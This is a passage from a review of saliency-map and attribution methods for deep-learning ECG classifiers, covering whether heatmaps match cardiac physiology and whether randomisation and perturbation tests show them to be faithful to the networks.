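The final choice is whether to use one colour scale for all leads or a separate scale for each. Suppose the highest score is 0.9 in V1 and 0.09 in aVR. On a shared scale, V1's peak is dark red and aVR is nearly blank. On separate scales, both peaks are dark red, and the reader cannot tell that one score is ten times the other. Riek and colleagues scale each lead separately in their average map of 83 ECGs from patients with blocked arteries, and report each lead's share of the total score as a separate figure. Without that figure, readers could see which parts of each lead scored highest, but not which leads contributed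 most to the total.

A few extreme values can leave the rest of a map almost blank, so Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile. In a recording with 60,000 voltages, this gives the 600 highest points the same colour, enough to fill one 100-millisecond QRS complex in all twelve leads. Scaling each patient's map to its own maximum can also mislead readers, because the darkest red then appears on every ECG, whether the network's score was high or close to zero.

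## Do the highlighted parts of the ECG match known physiology?

Researchers who check a heatmap usually compare it with what doctors already know about the disease. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) examined how studies of heart disease assess their explanations, covering heart scans and medical records as well as ECGs. *ECG-XPLAIM* (Pantelidis, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues, 2025) summarises the review's findings. It reports that 37% of studies compared explanations with earlier literature, 11% asked clinicians, 11% used statistics or other quantitative measures, and 43% did not assess the explanations' quality. (The total is 102%, perhaps because of rounding or because some studies used several approaches.) Clinicians have also rated heatmaps, including maps for heart attacks and for the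 patient's sex.

Comparing the highlighted parts of an ECG with the literature tests whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the model. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) examines faithfulness in its evaluation of common attribution methods.

### Atrial fibrillation and left bundle branch block

*Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (Bender, Beinecke and colleagues, 2022) averages attribution scores over hundreds of recordings, whereas many papers print a few coloured ECGs and note that the colours look sensible. The researchers took a network that another group had trained on more than two million Brazilian ECGs and ran it on 600 recordings from Chinese hospitals: 200 with atrial fibrillation, 200 with left bundle branch block and 200 normal ones. They computed the scores using integrated gradients,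 with a zero signal as the reference, and averaged them by recording, by lead and by position in the heartbeat.

A recording's average attribution score rose with the probability that the network gave to the disease. This would happen whether or not the highlighted parts matched physiology, because integrated gradients must add up to the difference between the network's output for the recording and its output for the reference input.

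The averages by lead are more informative. For both diseases, the average for V1 differed most between patients and healthy people. This fits textbook descriptions, since the small, rapid waves that replace P waves in atrial fibrillation are often clearest in V1, and left bundle branch block typically produces a deep S wave (the dip after the upward R wave) there. Left bundle branch block also broadens the R wave and removes the Q wave (the dip before the R wave) in leads on the left side of the heart, but the match was weaker in those leads. The typical average for V4 to V6 was close to zero, and Bender and colleagues suggest that the network may not have learned these signs. However, positive and negative scores within a lead can cancel, so a low average does not prove that the network did not use that lead.

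Bender and colleagues cut each recording into beats and aligned them so they could average the scores at each position. In normal recordings, the P wave had strongly negative scores for atrial fibrillation, as a cardiologist would expect, since a clear P wave is evidence against that diagnosis. In patients with atrial fibrillation, the highest scores fell on the R peaks, and individual maps rarely highlighted the places where P waves were missing. This difference may arise because the scores are measured against a flat reference signal, so a missing P wave gets no score.

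The T wave showed a similar imbalance in left bundle branch block, but here the reference is a less likely cause. The T wave normally points the same way as the QRS complex, but in this disease it points the opposite way. Normal T waves had clearly negative scores, while reversed ones had only small positive scores, although their voltage was far from zero. A cardiologist would use both normal and reversed T waves, but Bender and colleagues conclude that the network used normal ones to recognise healthy ECGs and did not use reversed ones to detect the disease.

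The same analysis on PTB-XL, a public collection of German ECGs from 1989 to 1996, produced similar patterns. The patterns therefore do not depend on one country's patients or machines, though they might still be specific to this network.

### Scores for each part of the beat

Wagner and colleagues trained two networks of their own on PTB-XL, a small one and a much deeper one. For each diagnosis, they took the 100 ECGs with the most confident predictions, computed plain gradients, and used their segmentation method to find the parts of the beat with the highest average scores. The two networks largely agreed:

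| Diagnosis | Textbook signs | Parts with high scores in both networks |
|---|---|---|
| Left ventricular hypertrophy (thickened muscle in the main pumping chamber) | Tall R waves in V5, deep S waves in V1 | R peaks in V5, V1 and V6; ST segment in V1 |
| Complete left bundle branch block | QRS complex of at least 120 milliseconds, mostly downward in V1 | R peak, end of the P wave, stretch before the QRS complex and start of the ST segment, all in V1 |
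| Old heart attack in the lower wall | Longer and deeper Q waves in II, III and aVF | Q wave in aVL, II, aVF and III |
| Old heart attack in the front wall | No R wave in V1 to V3 | From the start of the QRS complex to the R peak in V1 and V2 |

The highlights match known physiology best for the two heart attack diagnoses. These have different textbook locations, and the high scores moved accordingly, from the limb leads for one to V1 and V2 for the other. Lead aVL is not usually listed for the lower wall, but it equals half of lead I minus half of lead III, so a Q wave in lead III also affects aVL.

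The maps for hypertrophy only partly match known physiology. A common rule, the Sokolow-Lyon index, adds the height of the R wave in V5 to the depth of the S wave in V1 and counts a total above 3.5 millivolts as a sign of hypertrophy. The maps highlighted the R wave but gave little indication that the S wave mattered.

Selecting the 100 most confident predictions also makes agreement more likely, because those patients probably have the clearest signs. Doctors need more help with borderline ECGs, which the table does not cover.

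### Marks made by experts

In both of these studies, the researchers themselves judged whether the highlighted areas matched textbook physiology. For *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026), Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues instead asked two experts to mark the important parts of 20 ECGs, ten normal and ten abnormal, without seeing the original diagnosis or the network's output. The experts also marked the same heartbeats in CineECG, which uses the twelve leads to reconstruct the path of electrical activation through a three-dimensional model of the heart.

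The network classified ECGs as normal or abnormal with an accuracy of 83%. To colour the CineECG path, Dobiczek and colleagues added up the scores of all twelve leads at each instant. They then measured agreement with the experts using the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (part that both marked) / (part the experts marked + part the map marked).

A value of 1 means perfect overlap and 0 means none. The best method, integrated gradients, reached 0.47 on the ordinary ECG and 0.56 on the CineECG path.

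These values are weaker evidence of agreement with the experts than they appear, because a map that colours a whole recording gets a Dice coefficient of 2 × 0.3 / (0.3 + 1) = 0.46 if experts mark 30% of it. In the same study, scores from Kernel SHAP and LIME had almost no correlation with the experts' marks, yet these methods reached Dice coefficients of 0.42 on the ordinary ECG and 0.46 on CineECG. Integrated gradients did only slightly better on the ordinary ECG, and part of CineECG's advantage appeared even with methods that ranked the parts of the heartbeat no better than chance.

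The procedure also favoured high Dice coefficients. Dobiczek and colleagues chose the attribution method, the treatment of positive and negative scores, and the threshold for colouring a point to maximise the coefficient on the same 20 cases. They counted only the leads that an expert had marked, so colour in the other leads did not lower it.

On CineECG, agreement was higher when the network's prediction differed from the diagnosis (0.57) than when it matched (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues see this as useful for finding errors, because the map can locate the abnormality even when the network's answer is wrong. A doctor might conclude the opposite, because a map that an expert would approve of gives no warning that the answer is wrong. With only 20 cases, the difference may be due to chance.

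### Heart attacks and fast rhythms

*Unlocking the black box* (Krishna, Lang and colleagues, 2026) applied Grad-CAM, the plain gradient and a variant of SmoothGrad to a network that detects heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. The network, trained on 29,001 ECGs, reached an AUROC of 0.83. All three methods highlighted clinically relevant regions, but different ones on the same ECG. A heart attack can alter the Q wave, the ST segment and the T wave, so a map that highlights any of them can look right. If three conflicting maps all match known physiology, that match cannot show which one reflects what the network used.

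The same difficulty arises with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Shaulian and colleagues describe a network for this disease whose maps concentrated on the ST segment and T wave. Thick muscle can disturb this part of the beat, but it can also make R waves taller, so a map that highlighted the QRS complex would have seemed equally reasonable.

Pantelidis and colleagues used Grad-CAM for rhythm disorders and reported many physiologically sensible highlights. In atrial fibrillation, the highlights fell where the P wave would normally be. In Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, where an extra pathway activates part of the ventricles early, they fell on the slurred start of the QRS complex. In patients with pacemakers, they fell on the device's electrical spikes.

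The network's errors are more revealing. It wrongly reported atrial fibrillation in one patient who actually had an unusually long delay between the P wave and the QRS complex. The paper suggests that the network misjudged the P wave. In another patient, it may have mistaken a narrow QRS complex for a pacemaker spike. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from the map's colours and the wrong answer, and did not test them by changing the ECG. They also chose which examples to show, and did not report how often the maps looked sensible for right or wrong predictions.

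*Beyond black-box electrocardiogram analysis* (Pantelidis, Mystakidi and colleagues, 2026), a study of five fast rhythms, found that Grad-CAM could highlight the rapid waves of atrial flutter. But the network detected only 54% of flutter cases, and it sometimes reported flutter wrongly, which the authors attribute to noise being mistaken for extra P waves. In *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals*, Sangha, Mortazavi and colleagues (2022) consider Grad-CAM unsuitable for rhythm disorders because the evidence is a pattern that repeats across much of the recording, which a heatmap cannot define.

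### QRS complexes everywhere

The QRS complex is the most prominent feature in many of these maps, even when the disease affects a different part of the ECG. Atrial fibrillation usually leaves the shape of the QRS complex unchanged, but Bender and colleagues found the highest scores there. Jones, Deligianni and Dalton (2022), in *Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps*, found the same tendency in a network that sorted single heartbeats from two-lead recordings into eight types. They divided each map into blocks of 0.1 seconds and took the median score of each block for every type of beat. Scores were highest in the QRS complex of the first lead. For normal beats, the T wave in both leads had almost no influence, although a cardiologist would check it before calling a beat normal.

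Ventricular escape beats were an exception. These beats start in the ventricles when the heart's normal trigger fails, and their QRS complex is usually wide and oddly shaped, which a cardiologist would expect to see in both leads. The maps strongly highlighted the QRS complex in the second lead but not in the first. Most of these beats came from one patient, so Jones and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something about that patient's recording, such as its noise. They could not test this on new patients because none of the five people they held back had any of these beats.

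The attribution method can also cause a map to highlight the QRS complex. Wagner and colleagues tested this by training both of their network designs to measure the height of the P, R or T wave in each lead, which gave six experiments. A network that measures the T wave has to use the T wave, so the map should highlight that wave most strongly. Only the plain gradient put its highest scores on the correct wave in all six experiments. Integrated gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM favoured the R peak even when the network was measuring a P or T wave.

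Some highlighting of the R peak may be correct, because a network could use it as a landmark for finding the other waves. But integrated gradients also multiply by the voltage, which tends to give tall waves higher scores than low ones. In a patient with a conduction fault, Dobiczek and colleagues found that scores fell almost to zero wherever the trace crossed the baseline, and that the long, low T wave stayed below the threshold in nearly every lead although the experts had marked it. Bender and colleagues also used integrated gradients, so the highlighting of R peaks in their results may partly reflect the height of the wave.

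Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, got better results on a similar task with ECGradCAM, their version of Grad-CAM. When a network measured the QT interval, the colours marked the start of the QRS complex and the end of the T wave. When another measured the PR interval, they marked the right region but also the T wave, which plays no part in that interval. The researchers then replaced one wave at a time with a straight line. Removing the P wave raised the average error from 2.7 to 33 milliseconds, while removing the T wave raised it only to 3.8, so the T wave had made little difference to the measurement despite being highlighted.

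Highlighted leads can be just as hard to interpret. Sangha and colleagues trained a network on pictures of ECGs in several page layouts and averaged Grad-CAM maps over the 25 most confident predictions of each type of bundle branch block. For right bundle branch block, the most important region was V4 and V5 in the standard layout, but V1 to V3 when the same kinds of recording appeared in another layout. The best-known sign of right bundle branch block is a second R wave in V1. They conclude that the network found the clinically important leads, but page layout does not affect the heart's electrical activity.

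Saliency maps can also highlight noise instead of the heartbeat. In several ECGs where the network missed atrial fibrillation, Bender and colleagues found the highest scores on noise or a drifting baseline. The network gave one of these ECGs a probability of atrial fibrillation of only 0.008, and a doctor who saw its map would have had good reason to distrust the result. But the network correctly predicted atrial fibrillation, with a probability of 0.904, in another ECG whose scores were concentrated on noise, so highlighted noise is not a reliable sign of an error.

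### What a highlighted T wave could mean

A map could colour the T wave for several reasons, and each would lead a doctor to check something different. The network may have responded to the wave's height, which can rise when potassium is high, or to an unusual shape, such as a notch. It may have used the end of the wave to judge the QT interval, or compared the wave's direction with that of the QRS complex. If the map shows only absolute values, the network may even have used a normal T wave as evidence against a disease.

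The R peaks in atrial fibrillation are an example of this ambiguity. Their colour could reflect the shape of the QRS complex or the irregular time between beats. Because the shape is similar in healthy people, Bender and colleagues assume that their network used the timing, but they acknowledge that they cannot confirm this from the scores. They regard their results for left bundle branch block as more reliable, since that diagnosis depends on the shape of a single beat.

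Wagner and colleagues faced the same problem with the width of the QRS complex, which no single coloured point can represent, so they used another technique, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). They collected ECGs with a QRS complex wider than 120 milliseconds and a random set without this feature, then trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups by activity in one of the network's inner layers. The classifier gave them a direction in that layer that corresponds to a wider QRS complex. They then checked whether a small step in that direction raised the network's score for left bundle branch block in many ECGs.

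It did so consistently across ten separately trained copies of each network. Similarly, the Sokolow-Lyon index raised the score for hypertrophy, and abnormal Q waves raised the score for old heart attacks. These results are stronger evidence that the networks learned textbook criteria than a highlighted QRS complex is, because they concern named properties. The evidence is still indirect, because ECGs with wide QRS complexes also differ from others in ways such as which way the T wave points, and the direction found in the inner layer may include those differences too.

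### New signs of sex and age

Maps that don't match known physiology could, in principle, reveal something new. Cardiologists can hardly tell a patient's sex from an ECG, but a network that Hicks and colleagues trained on 8,939 Danish adults identified it with 89% accuracy in a second group of 6,667. In the eight ECGs that Hicks and colleagues display, the colours centre on the QRS complex, especially the downslope of the R wave, which they propose as a new marker of sex.

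Replacing the QRS complex with a straight line reduced accuracy from 89% to 62%, while removing the T wave reduced it to 80% and removing the P wave to 87.5%. This supports the importance of the QRS complex but does not single out the downslope, because the test removed the whole complex. The T wave also appears to matter more than the proposed explanation suggests.

In a second, more demanding test, Hicks and colleagues built a simple statistical model from QRS duration and the height and timing of the R and S waves, which together determine the downslope. It reached 73%, compared with 69% for QRS duration alone, which was already known to differ between the sexes. Adding the R and S wave features therefore closed 4 of the 20 percentage points between QRS duration and the network. Hicks and colleagues accept that the downslope is probably not the network's only source of information and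 note that a simple model could miss a more complicated relationship.

Other teams have not found the same marker. In *Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms*, Grad-CAM for female sex strongly highlighted the T wave in ECGs from women but not in those from men. Sangha and colleagues found no interpretable pattern in their maps for sex, although their network reached an AUROC of 0.93. These teams used different networks and recordings, so each may have found part of the answer, and the R-wave downslope remains a hypothesis for now.

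Results for age have been somewhat more consistent. Networks can estimate age from an ECG, and earlier work cited by *Using explainable AI to investigate electrocardiogram changes during healthy aging* did so with an average error of about seven years. In *AI-ECG-derived biological age as a predictor of mortality*, the maps emphasised the P wave, the stretch between it and the QRS complex, and the flat stretch between beats. The estimated age was also associated with the duration and height of the P wave. The study of demographic features likewise found that the P wave and PR interval stood out in older people, along with the T wave.

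Highlighting the P wave is reasonable, since atrial fibrillation becomes more common with age. Highlighting on the flat stretch between beats is harder to explain. This stretch shortens when the heart beats faster, and recording noise is easiest to see there, so the highlighting might reflect the heart itself, the heart rate or the equipment.

Following people over time can test whether those whose ECGs show more ageing later develop more heart disease, which a saliency map cannot do. If they do, the ageing effects are probably relevant to health. *Explainable AI associates ECG aging effects with increased cardiovascular risk* (Hempel, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports such an association in a longitudinal population study. To confirm a particular ECG sign, researchers would also need to define it as a measurement, test it in patients from other hospitals, and show that it predicts disease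 after accounting for actual age and signs doctors already use.

Wagner and colleagues made a more modest discovery by sorting the saliency maps of ECGs with one diagnosis, an old heart attack in the front wall and the wall between the ventricles, into two groups. In one group, small R waves remained in some of the leads from V1 to V3. With the smaller network, 69% of that group were women, compared with 53% of all patients with the diagnosis. A closer analysis of ten of these women's ECGs showed that they would count as normal variants by modern standards, and that the original diagnoses reflected older criteria. Ten ECGs is a small sample, and the deeper network showed almost no difference between the sexes, but other cardiologists can check the finding by rereading the recordings without a heatmap.

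## Do heatmaps show what the network actually used?

A heatmap can agree with cardiology textbooks and still misrepresent the network, so researchers test faithfulness by experimenting on the network itself. Because nobody knows exactly which voltages a trained network used, they look for properties that a faithful map should have. The five usual tests look for different properties, and an attribution method that does well in one often does badly in another.

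| Test | What researchers do | What a good result would show | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between methods | Apply several attribution methods to the same network and ECG | The map does not depend much on the choice of method | All the methods may share a bias, such as a preference for tall waves |
| Stability | Train the same network design again from new random weights and compare the maps | The map is not peculiar to one training run | A method that coloured every QRS complex would be perfectly stable |
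| Weight randomisation | Replace the trained weights with random ones and compute the map again | The map depends on what the network learned | The map may depend on the weights and still put the colour in the wrong place |
| Perturbation | Alter the highest-ranked points and run the network again | The network's output depends on those points | The output may change because the altered ECG looks unnatural |
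| Localisation | Check whether the highest scores fall on a beat known to be abnormal | The map separates abnormal beats from normal ones | The network may have used something other than the abnormal beat |

### Ninety networks from one hospital

Arends and colleagues ran the first four tests on the same 90 networks. They collected 873,710 ECGs recorded from 192,257 patients at University Medical Center Utrecht between 1997 and 2020. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The diagnoses were normal, slow and fast sinus rhythm, atrial fibrillation, first-degree atrioventricular block (a long PR interval), right and left bundle branch block, low QRS voltage, and left ventricular hypertrophy. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

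They then applied 12 attribution methods to ECGs from 250 patients kept out of the training data. Eight were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The other four were a sampling estimate of Shapley values, two SHAP variants based on gradients and on DeepLIFT, and integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies. The experiments produced more than 1.5 million maps, but the findings about heatmaps come from 1,351 recordings, because nearly all of the 873,710 ECGs were used for training.

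Two details of the set-up affect what the maps could show. Each network received only a median beat from eight leads, so the atrial fibrillation networks could not use the irregular spacing of beats and had to rely on the shape of the waves. The labels came from the GE program, with any corrections a physician had made, so the networks largely learned to reproduce the output of written rules. For a diagnosis such as first-degree block, the rule concerns one measurement.

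### Agreement between methods

To compare two maps of the same ECG, Arends and colleagues smoothed both slightly and calculated the Pearson correlation

r = Σ (a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[ Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (b − b̄)² ],

where a and b are the two maps' scores at the same point, and ā and b̄ are the average scores. A value of 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no linear relationship.

Correlations between different families of methods were all low. The plain gradient agreed best with SmoothGrad, which averages plain gradients. Gradient times input starts from the same gradients but did not correlate with either method. It correlated moderately with the methods that use a reference ECG. Multiplying by the voltage apparently changes a map more than using many gradients instead of one.

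Low agreement between families does not show that any method is wrong. The plain gradient measures sensitivity and integrated gradients measure contribution, so they can correctly give different answers for the same network. Arends and colleagues therefore use these correlations to describe the methods, not to test their faithfulness.

Disagreement between closely related methods is harder to justify. Correlations among the Grad-CAM methods were mostly below 0.10. Among the methods that use a reference input, correlations ranged from 0.96 for the closest pair to 0.34 for the SHAP variant based on DeepLIFT.

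Beck and John (2025), in *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms*, found a similar problem when they computed SHAP values for one heartbeat in four ways. All four calculations estimate Shapley values, so large differences must come from the approximations or the reference. Kernel SHAP and a calculation based on shuffling the data gave cluttered maps with abrupt jumps. The calculations based on gradients and on DeepLIFT gave smoother maps, which Beck and John preferred because they were easier to interpret. However, a smoother map could be the less accurate estimate, and only a test on the network could show which is better. Even with the preferred methods, the highlighting differed between beats that had the same correct diagnosis.

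### Should retrained networks agree?

To test stability, Arends and colleagues compared each method's maps across the ten networks with the same diagnosis. Guided Grad-CAM was the least stable, with an average correlation of 0.29, and SmoothGrad the most stable, with 0.82. Most methods fell between 0.41 and 0.65. Grad-CAM had the widest spread, with a standard deviation of 0.39, so two networks could give similar Grad-CAM maps for one ECG and unrelated maps for another.

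Stability varied much less with the diagnosis than with the method. Averaged over all methods, it ranged from 0.54 for low QRS voltage and hypertrophy to 0.62 for first-degree block. A single interval defines first-degree block, so one might have expected its stability to be much higher.

Arends and colleagues consider this instability a failing of the methods. They cite a requirement from Sundararajan and colleagues' work on integrated gradients that two networks computing the same function should receive the same map. But the ten networks probably do not compute the same function. Their AUROCs above 0.95 mean that each separates patients with the diagnosis from those without it, and there may be several ways to do so. In left bundle branch block, for example, one network could rely on the deep S wave in V1 and another on the broad R wave in V6. Faithful maps of those two networks should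 differ. Arends and colleagues acknowledge that different starting weights can lead to different but equally valid solutions, but the test cannot distinguish differences between solutions from noise in the method.

Training can change which waves a map highlights. *Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations* describes networks that were trained on other ECG tasks first and always on atrial fibrillation last. Freezing a layer preserves what it learned in the earlier task. In a network first trained to recognise rhythms, freezing no layers or only three left some emphasis on the P wave and the flat stretch between beats. With more frozen layers, the emphasis moved to the R peaks. A cardiologist would accept either pattern as evidence about atrial fibrillation, and the network may really have changed what it used.

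A cross-check could help separate the two explanations. Suppose the map for network A highlights V1 and the map for network B highlights V6. If altering V1 worsens only network A's performance and altering V6 worsens only network B's, the networks use different evidence and both maps are right. If altering V1 worsens both equally, at least one map is incomplete.

The instability matters less to a hospital checking one particular network than to a researcher looking for new signs of disease. A team that trains one network and proposes a new marker from its heatmap might have proposed a different marker after a second training run. The R-wave downslope that Hicks and colleagues suggested as a marker of sex would be more convincing if heatmaps from many retrained networks highlighted it too.

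A map should also stay consistent under changes that have nothing to do with the heart, such as starting the recording a fraction of a second later. Getnet and colleagues show how integrated gradients can fail to do this when the reference is a real resting ECG. They compared two stretches of a person's ECG while running with the same recording of that person sitting. The stretches began at different points in the heartbeat, so their waves lined up differently with the reference, and the gradients were inconsistent.

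Their remedy is to shift the reference to the position where its point-by-point products with the new ECG have the largest sum. Tall R peaks add most to that sum, so the procedure will mostly match R peak to R peak. Two aligned R peaks of similar height differ by almost nothing, so the QRS complex may get little colour. When a runner's heart speeds up, the P and T waves move closer to the QRS complex and no longer match the reference. Getnet and colleagues report that the P and T waves had the highest scores for recognising physical exertion. The network may have used these waves, but the choice of reference would favour the same result.

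### Maps that survive random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the randomisation test for networks that classify images. The test compares heatmaps made before and after randomising a network's weights. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot show what the trained network learned. Arends and colleagues note that some methods produced nearly identical heatmaps of images after researchers randomised the weights. Such heatmaps depend mainly on the image.

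Arends and colleagues ran the test on one of their atrial fibrillation networks, randomising the layers one at a time from the output to the input and comparing the new map with the original after each step. For every method, the correlation between the maps fell within the first three steps, along with the network's AUROC. For most methods it ended close to zero. It fell more slowly for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, and some correlation remained even after the whole network was random.

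Part of this difference may come from how the methods treat plus and minus signs. Suppose the trained network gives four neighbouring points the scores 0, 3, −3 and 0, and the randomised network gives them 0, 3, 3 and 0. Both maps highlight the same two points, but their correlation is 0. If the maps show absolute values instead, they are identical and the correlation is 1. Plain gradient maps usually show absolute values, and SmoothGrad usually averages them. If Arends and colleagues followed this convention, the test was stricter for these two methods than for methods with signed scores, whose maps could have zero correlation while still highlighting the same waves.

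A heatmap from a network with random weights can still highlight certain waves because the network's filters respond to the input. Whatever their weights, most filters respond more strongly to a steep, tall QRS complex than to a flat stretch. Guided backpropagation may be especially prone to this because it discards negative signals on the way back through the network, which leaves less for the learned weights to cancel out.

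SmoothGrad was the most stable method and came first in the perturbation test, but it was one of the three that did not fully pass randomisation. These results are compatible if part of a SmoothGrad map comes from the shape of the ECG and the design of the network, and part comes from the learned weights. The first part would survive randomisation, and it would also raise the stability score because the ten retrained networks share it. The second would explain why altering the highlighted points does so much damage.

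The stability figure of 0.82 would be easier to interpret if we also knew the correlation between the maps of trained and untrained networks. If that correlation were 0.7, 0.82 would be unimpressive, but if it were 0.1, most of the agreement would have to come from training. Arends and colleagues conclude that clinicians might rely on colours with no connection to the network's reasoning. That seems too strong for SmoothGrad, whose map lost most of its resemblance to the original as the network's accuracy fell.

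### Altering the highest-ranked points

In the perturbation test, Arends and colleagues altered the 1% of voltages with the highest absolute scores, then the next 1%, and so on for 30 steps. They replaced each voltage with a value interpolated from its neighbours plus a little random noise. Simply setting the voltages to zero would leave gaps, and the position of the gaps could itself reveal the diagnosis to the network. The AUROC after altering 30% of the input depended heavily on the method:

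| Method that ranked the voltages | AUROC after altering 30% |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | About 0.50 |
| Plain gradient, gradient times input, SHAP variant based on DeepLIFT | About 0.65 |
| Most other methods | About 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

The networks did no better than chance when the points that SmoothGrad ranked highest were altered, but they still separated patients well when Grad-CAM's top points were altered. Arends and colleagues report that the developers of xECGArch, a network designed to be interpretable, also found that Grad-CAM-type methods often did poorly in perturbation tests.

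The test may be unfair to Grad-CAM. In a one-dimensional network, Grad-CAM produces a single strip of scores for all leads, so it cannot select one lead. If a beat lasts one second and has 500 samples in each of eight leads, it contains 4,000 voltages, and the first 1% is 40 voltages. A method that scores leads separately could place all 40 in V1 and cover 80 milliseconds, most of a QRS complex. Grad-CAM would have to take five samples from every lead, which covers only 10 milliseconds. It would therefore do less damage at this stage, even if its highest scores were at exactly the right moment.

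Grad-CAM's coarseness should have mattered little by the last step, when 30 per cent of the voltages had been altered. That is 300 milliseconds in every lead, enough to cover the whole P wave and QRS complex. If Grad-CAM had found the moments that mattered, altering that much of the beat should have badly harmed the networks' performance. Coarseness might explain why the AUROC fell slowly at first, but it hardly explains why it was still 0.92 at the end. The networks may have had other evidence elsewhere in the beat. Or the ranking by absolute value may have worked against Grad-CAM, because it would have placed any strongly negative scores, which mark evidence against the diagnosis, near the top. Altering those points in a patient with the disease could even raise the network's score for that disease.

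The test also favors gradient methods. A plain gradient ranks voltages by how much the score responds to a tiny change, and the test adds small random changes to the voltages. SmoothGrad is even closer to the test because it computes its gradients on noisy copies of the ECG. An AUROC of 0.50 therefore shows that SmoothGrad found points where small changes easily disrupt the network's output. Those points may carry the signs of the disease, or they may be points where scattered noise produces an ECG unlike any in the training data.

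Adding noise to 30% of the voltages would probably harm any ECG network to some extent, so it would help to compare each method with randomly chosen points. Arends and colleagues give no figure for random points in their text. If random points also lowered the AUROC to about 0.75, most of the 12 methods would have done no better than random selection. If they left it at 0.95, even Grad-CAM would have identified some points that mattered to the network.

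### Finding the abnormal beat

Suh and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Grad-CAM. Their network classified about eight seconds of single-lead ECG as containing only normal beats, a premature beat from the atria, or one from the ventricles. The recordings came from Icentia11K, a public collection in which every beat is labelled, so they could check whether Grad-CAM highlighted the abnormal ones.

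They measured this in two ways. The pointing game records whether the single highest score lies on an abnormal beat. The localisation score compares areas. If the abnormal beats contain n points, the program takes the n points with the highest scores and calculates

IoU = (points in both sets) / (points in either set).

A value of 1 means that the two sets are identical. Because both contain n points, the IoU can also be converted into the rough share of top-ranked points that fall on abnormal beats:

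| Method | Localisation score (IoU) | Approximate share of top points on abnormal beats | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.48 | 65% | 70% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 48% | 57% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 37% | 68% |
| Plain gradient | 0.19 | 32% | 36% |
| LIME | 0.12 | 22% | 34% |
| Random scores | 0.11 | 20% | 19% |

Grad-CAM scores much higher than the other methods on area but only slightly higher on the pointing game. This is largely because Suh and colleagues counted everything from the midpoint before an R peak to the midpoint after it as part of the beat, including the flat stretches. A method that highlighted only a misshapen QRS complex would cover a small part of that area, and the rest of its top-ranked points would have to fall elsewhere. Grad-CAM colours broad patches, which fill a whole beat more easily. Its main disadvantage in Utrecht, losing the differences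 between leads, did not arise here because there was only one lead.

The localisation test also assumes that the network used the abnormal beat itself. A premature atrial beat can look almost normal and stand out only because it comes too early, so a network may need the preceding beat to judge the timing. A faithful map would then highlight both beats and get a lower score. As in a comparison with experts' marks, a high score is therefore stronger evidence that a map is plausible than that it is faithful.

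The study's third measure, the degradation score, is a perturbation test. Suh and colleagues divided the recording into windows of 16 samples (64 milliseconds) and replaced each window with its own average, which removes detail but keeps the rough level of the trace. They did this once starting from the highest-ranked window and once starting from the lowest, and measured the area between the two curves of the network's output. If a ranking is good, the output falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second, so the area between the curves is large.

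Grad-CAM had no real lead on the one measure that tested the network's behaviour. It scored 0.89, compared with 0.00 for random scores, but integrated gradients also scored 0.89, and gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP all scored 0.88. The plain gradient scored only 0.35, although it was among the better methods in Utrecht. Saturation could be one reason, because Suh and colleagues used only ECGs that the network had classified correctly with a probability above 90%, and a gradient can be close to zero when the evidence is very strong. Averaging a whole window is also a large change, and a gradient only predicts the effect of small ones.

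The plain gradient and guided backpropagation have identical results to four decimal places on all three measures. The two methods pass signals back through the network differently, so exact agreement is very unlikely unless the software never applied guided backpropagation's special rule. Guided Grad-CAM relies on the same rule, so its scores may also come from something other than the intended method.

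### A favourable study of single beats

Fatima, Abadian and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, report good results on perturbation and randomisation tests. Their network sorted single heartbeats from one lead into five classes with 98.5% accuracy, and they explained it with Grad-CAM and integrated gradients.

When Fatima and colleagues removed the 20% of the beat with the highest heatmap scores, the network's confidence fell by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% when they removed a random 20%. They also started from an empty signal and inserted the highest-scoring parts first. With 30% inserted, the network regained 91.3% of its original confidence. The area under the insertion curve, where 1 is the best possible result, was 0.89 for the heatmaps and 0.51 for random rankings. After they randomised the network's weights,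 the correlation between the new heatmaps and the originals was 0.18.

The result is better than chance, but the test was easy to pass. Each beat lasted 519 milliseconds, so the top 20% covered about 104 milliseconds, roughly the length of a QRS complex. The maps assigned 61.4% of the importance to the QRS complex. Deleting the QRS complex from a single beat in a single lead would leave almost any network with little information to use. A crude rule that always ranked the tallest wave first might have done as well as Grad-CAM or integrated gradients, and would have been a stricter comparison than random points.

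The literature has no agreed threshold for how much correlation may remain after randomisation, so the conclusion depends heavily on the one researchers choose. Fatima and colleagues regard a remaining correlation of 0.18 as proof that the maps depend on what the network learned, whereas Arends and colleagues count a correlation that stays above zero against a method. A map that has lost most of its structure but kept a little fits both descriptions.

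The paper also contains errors that lower confidence in its numbers. It gives a confidence interval that runs from 0.76 down to 0.72 for a value of 0.79, and it reports two different scores for the same class of beats. Neither error directly involves the heatmaps.

Set side by side, the three perturbation tests turn out to have little in common apart from the name:

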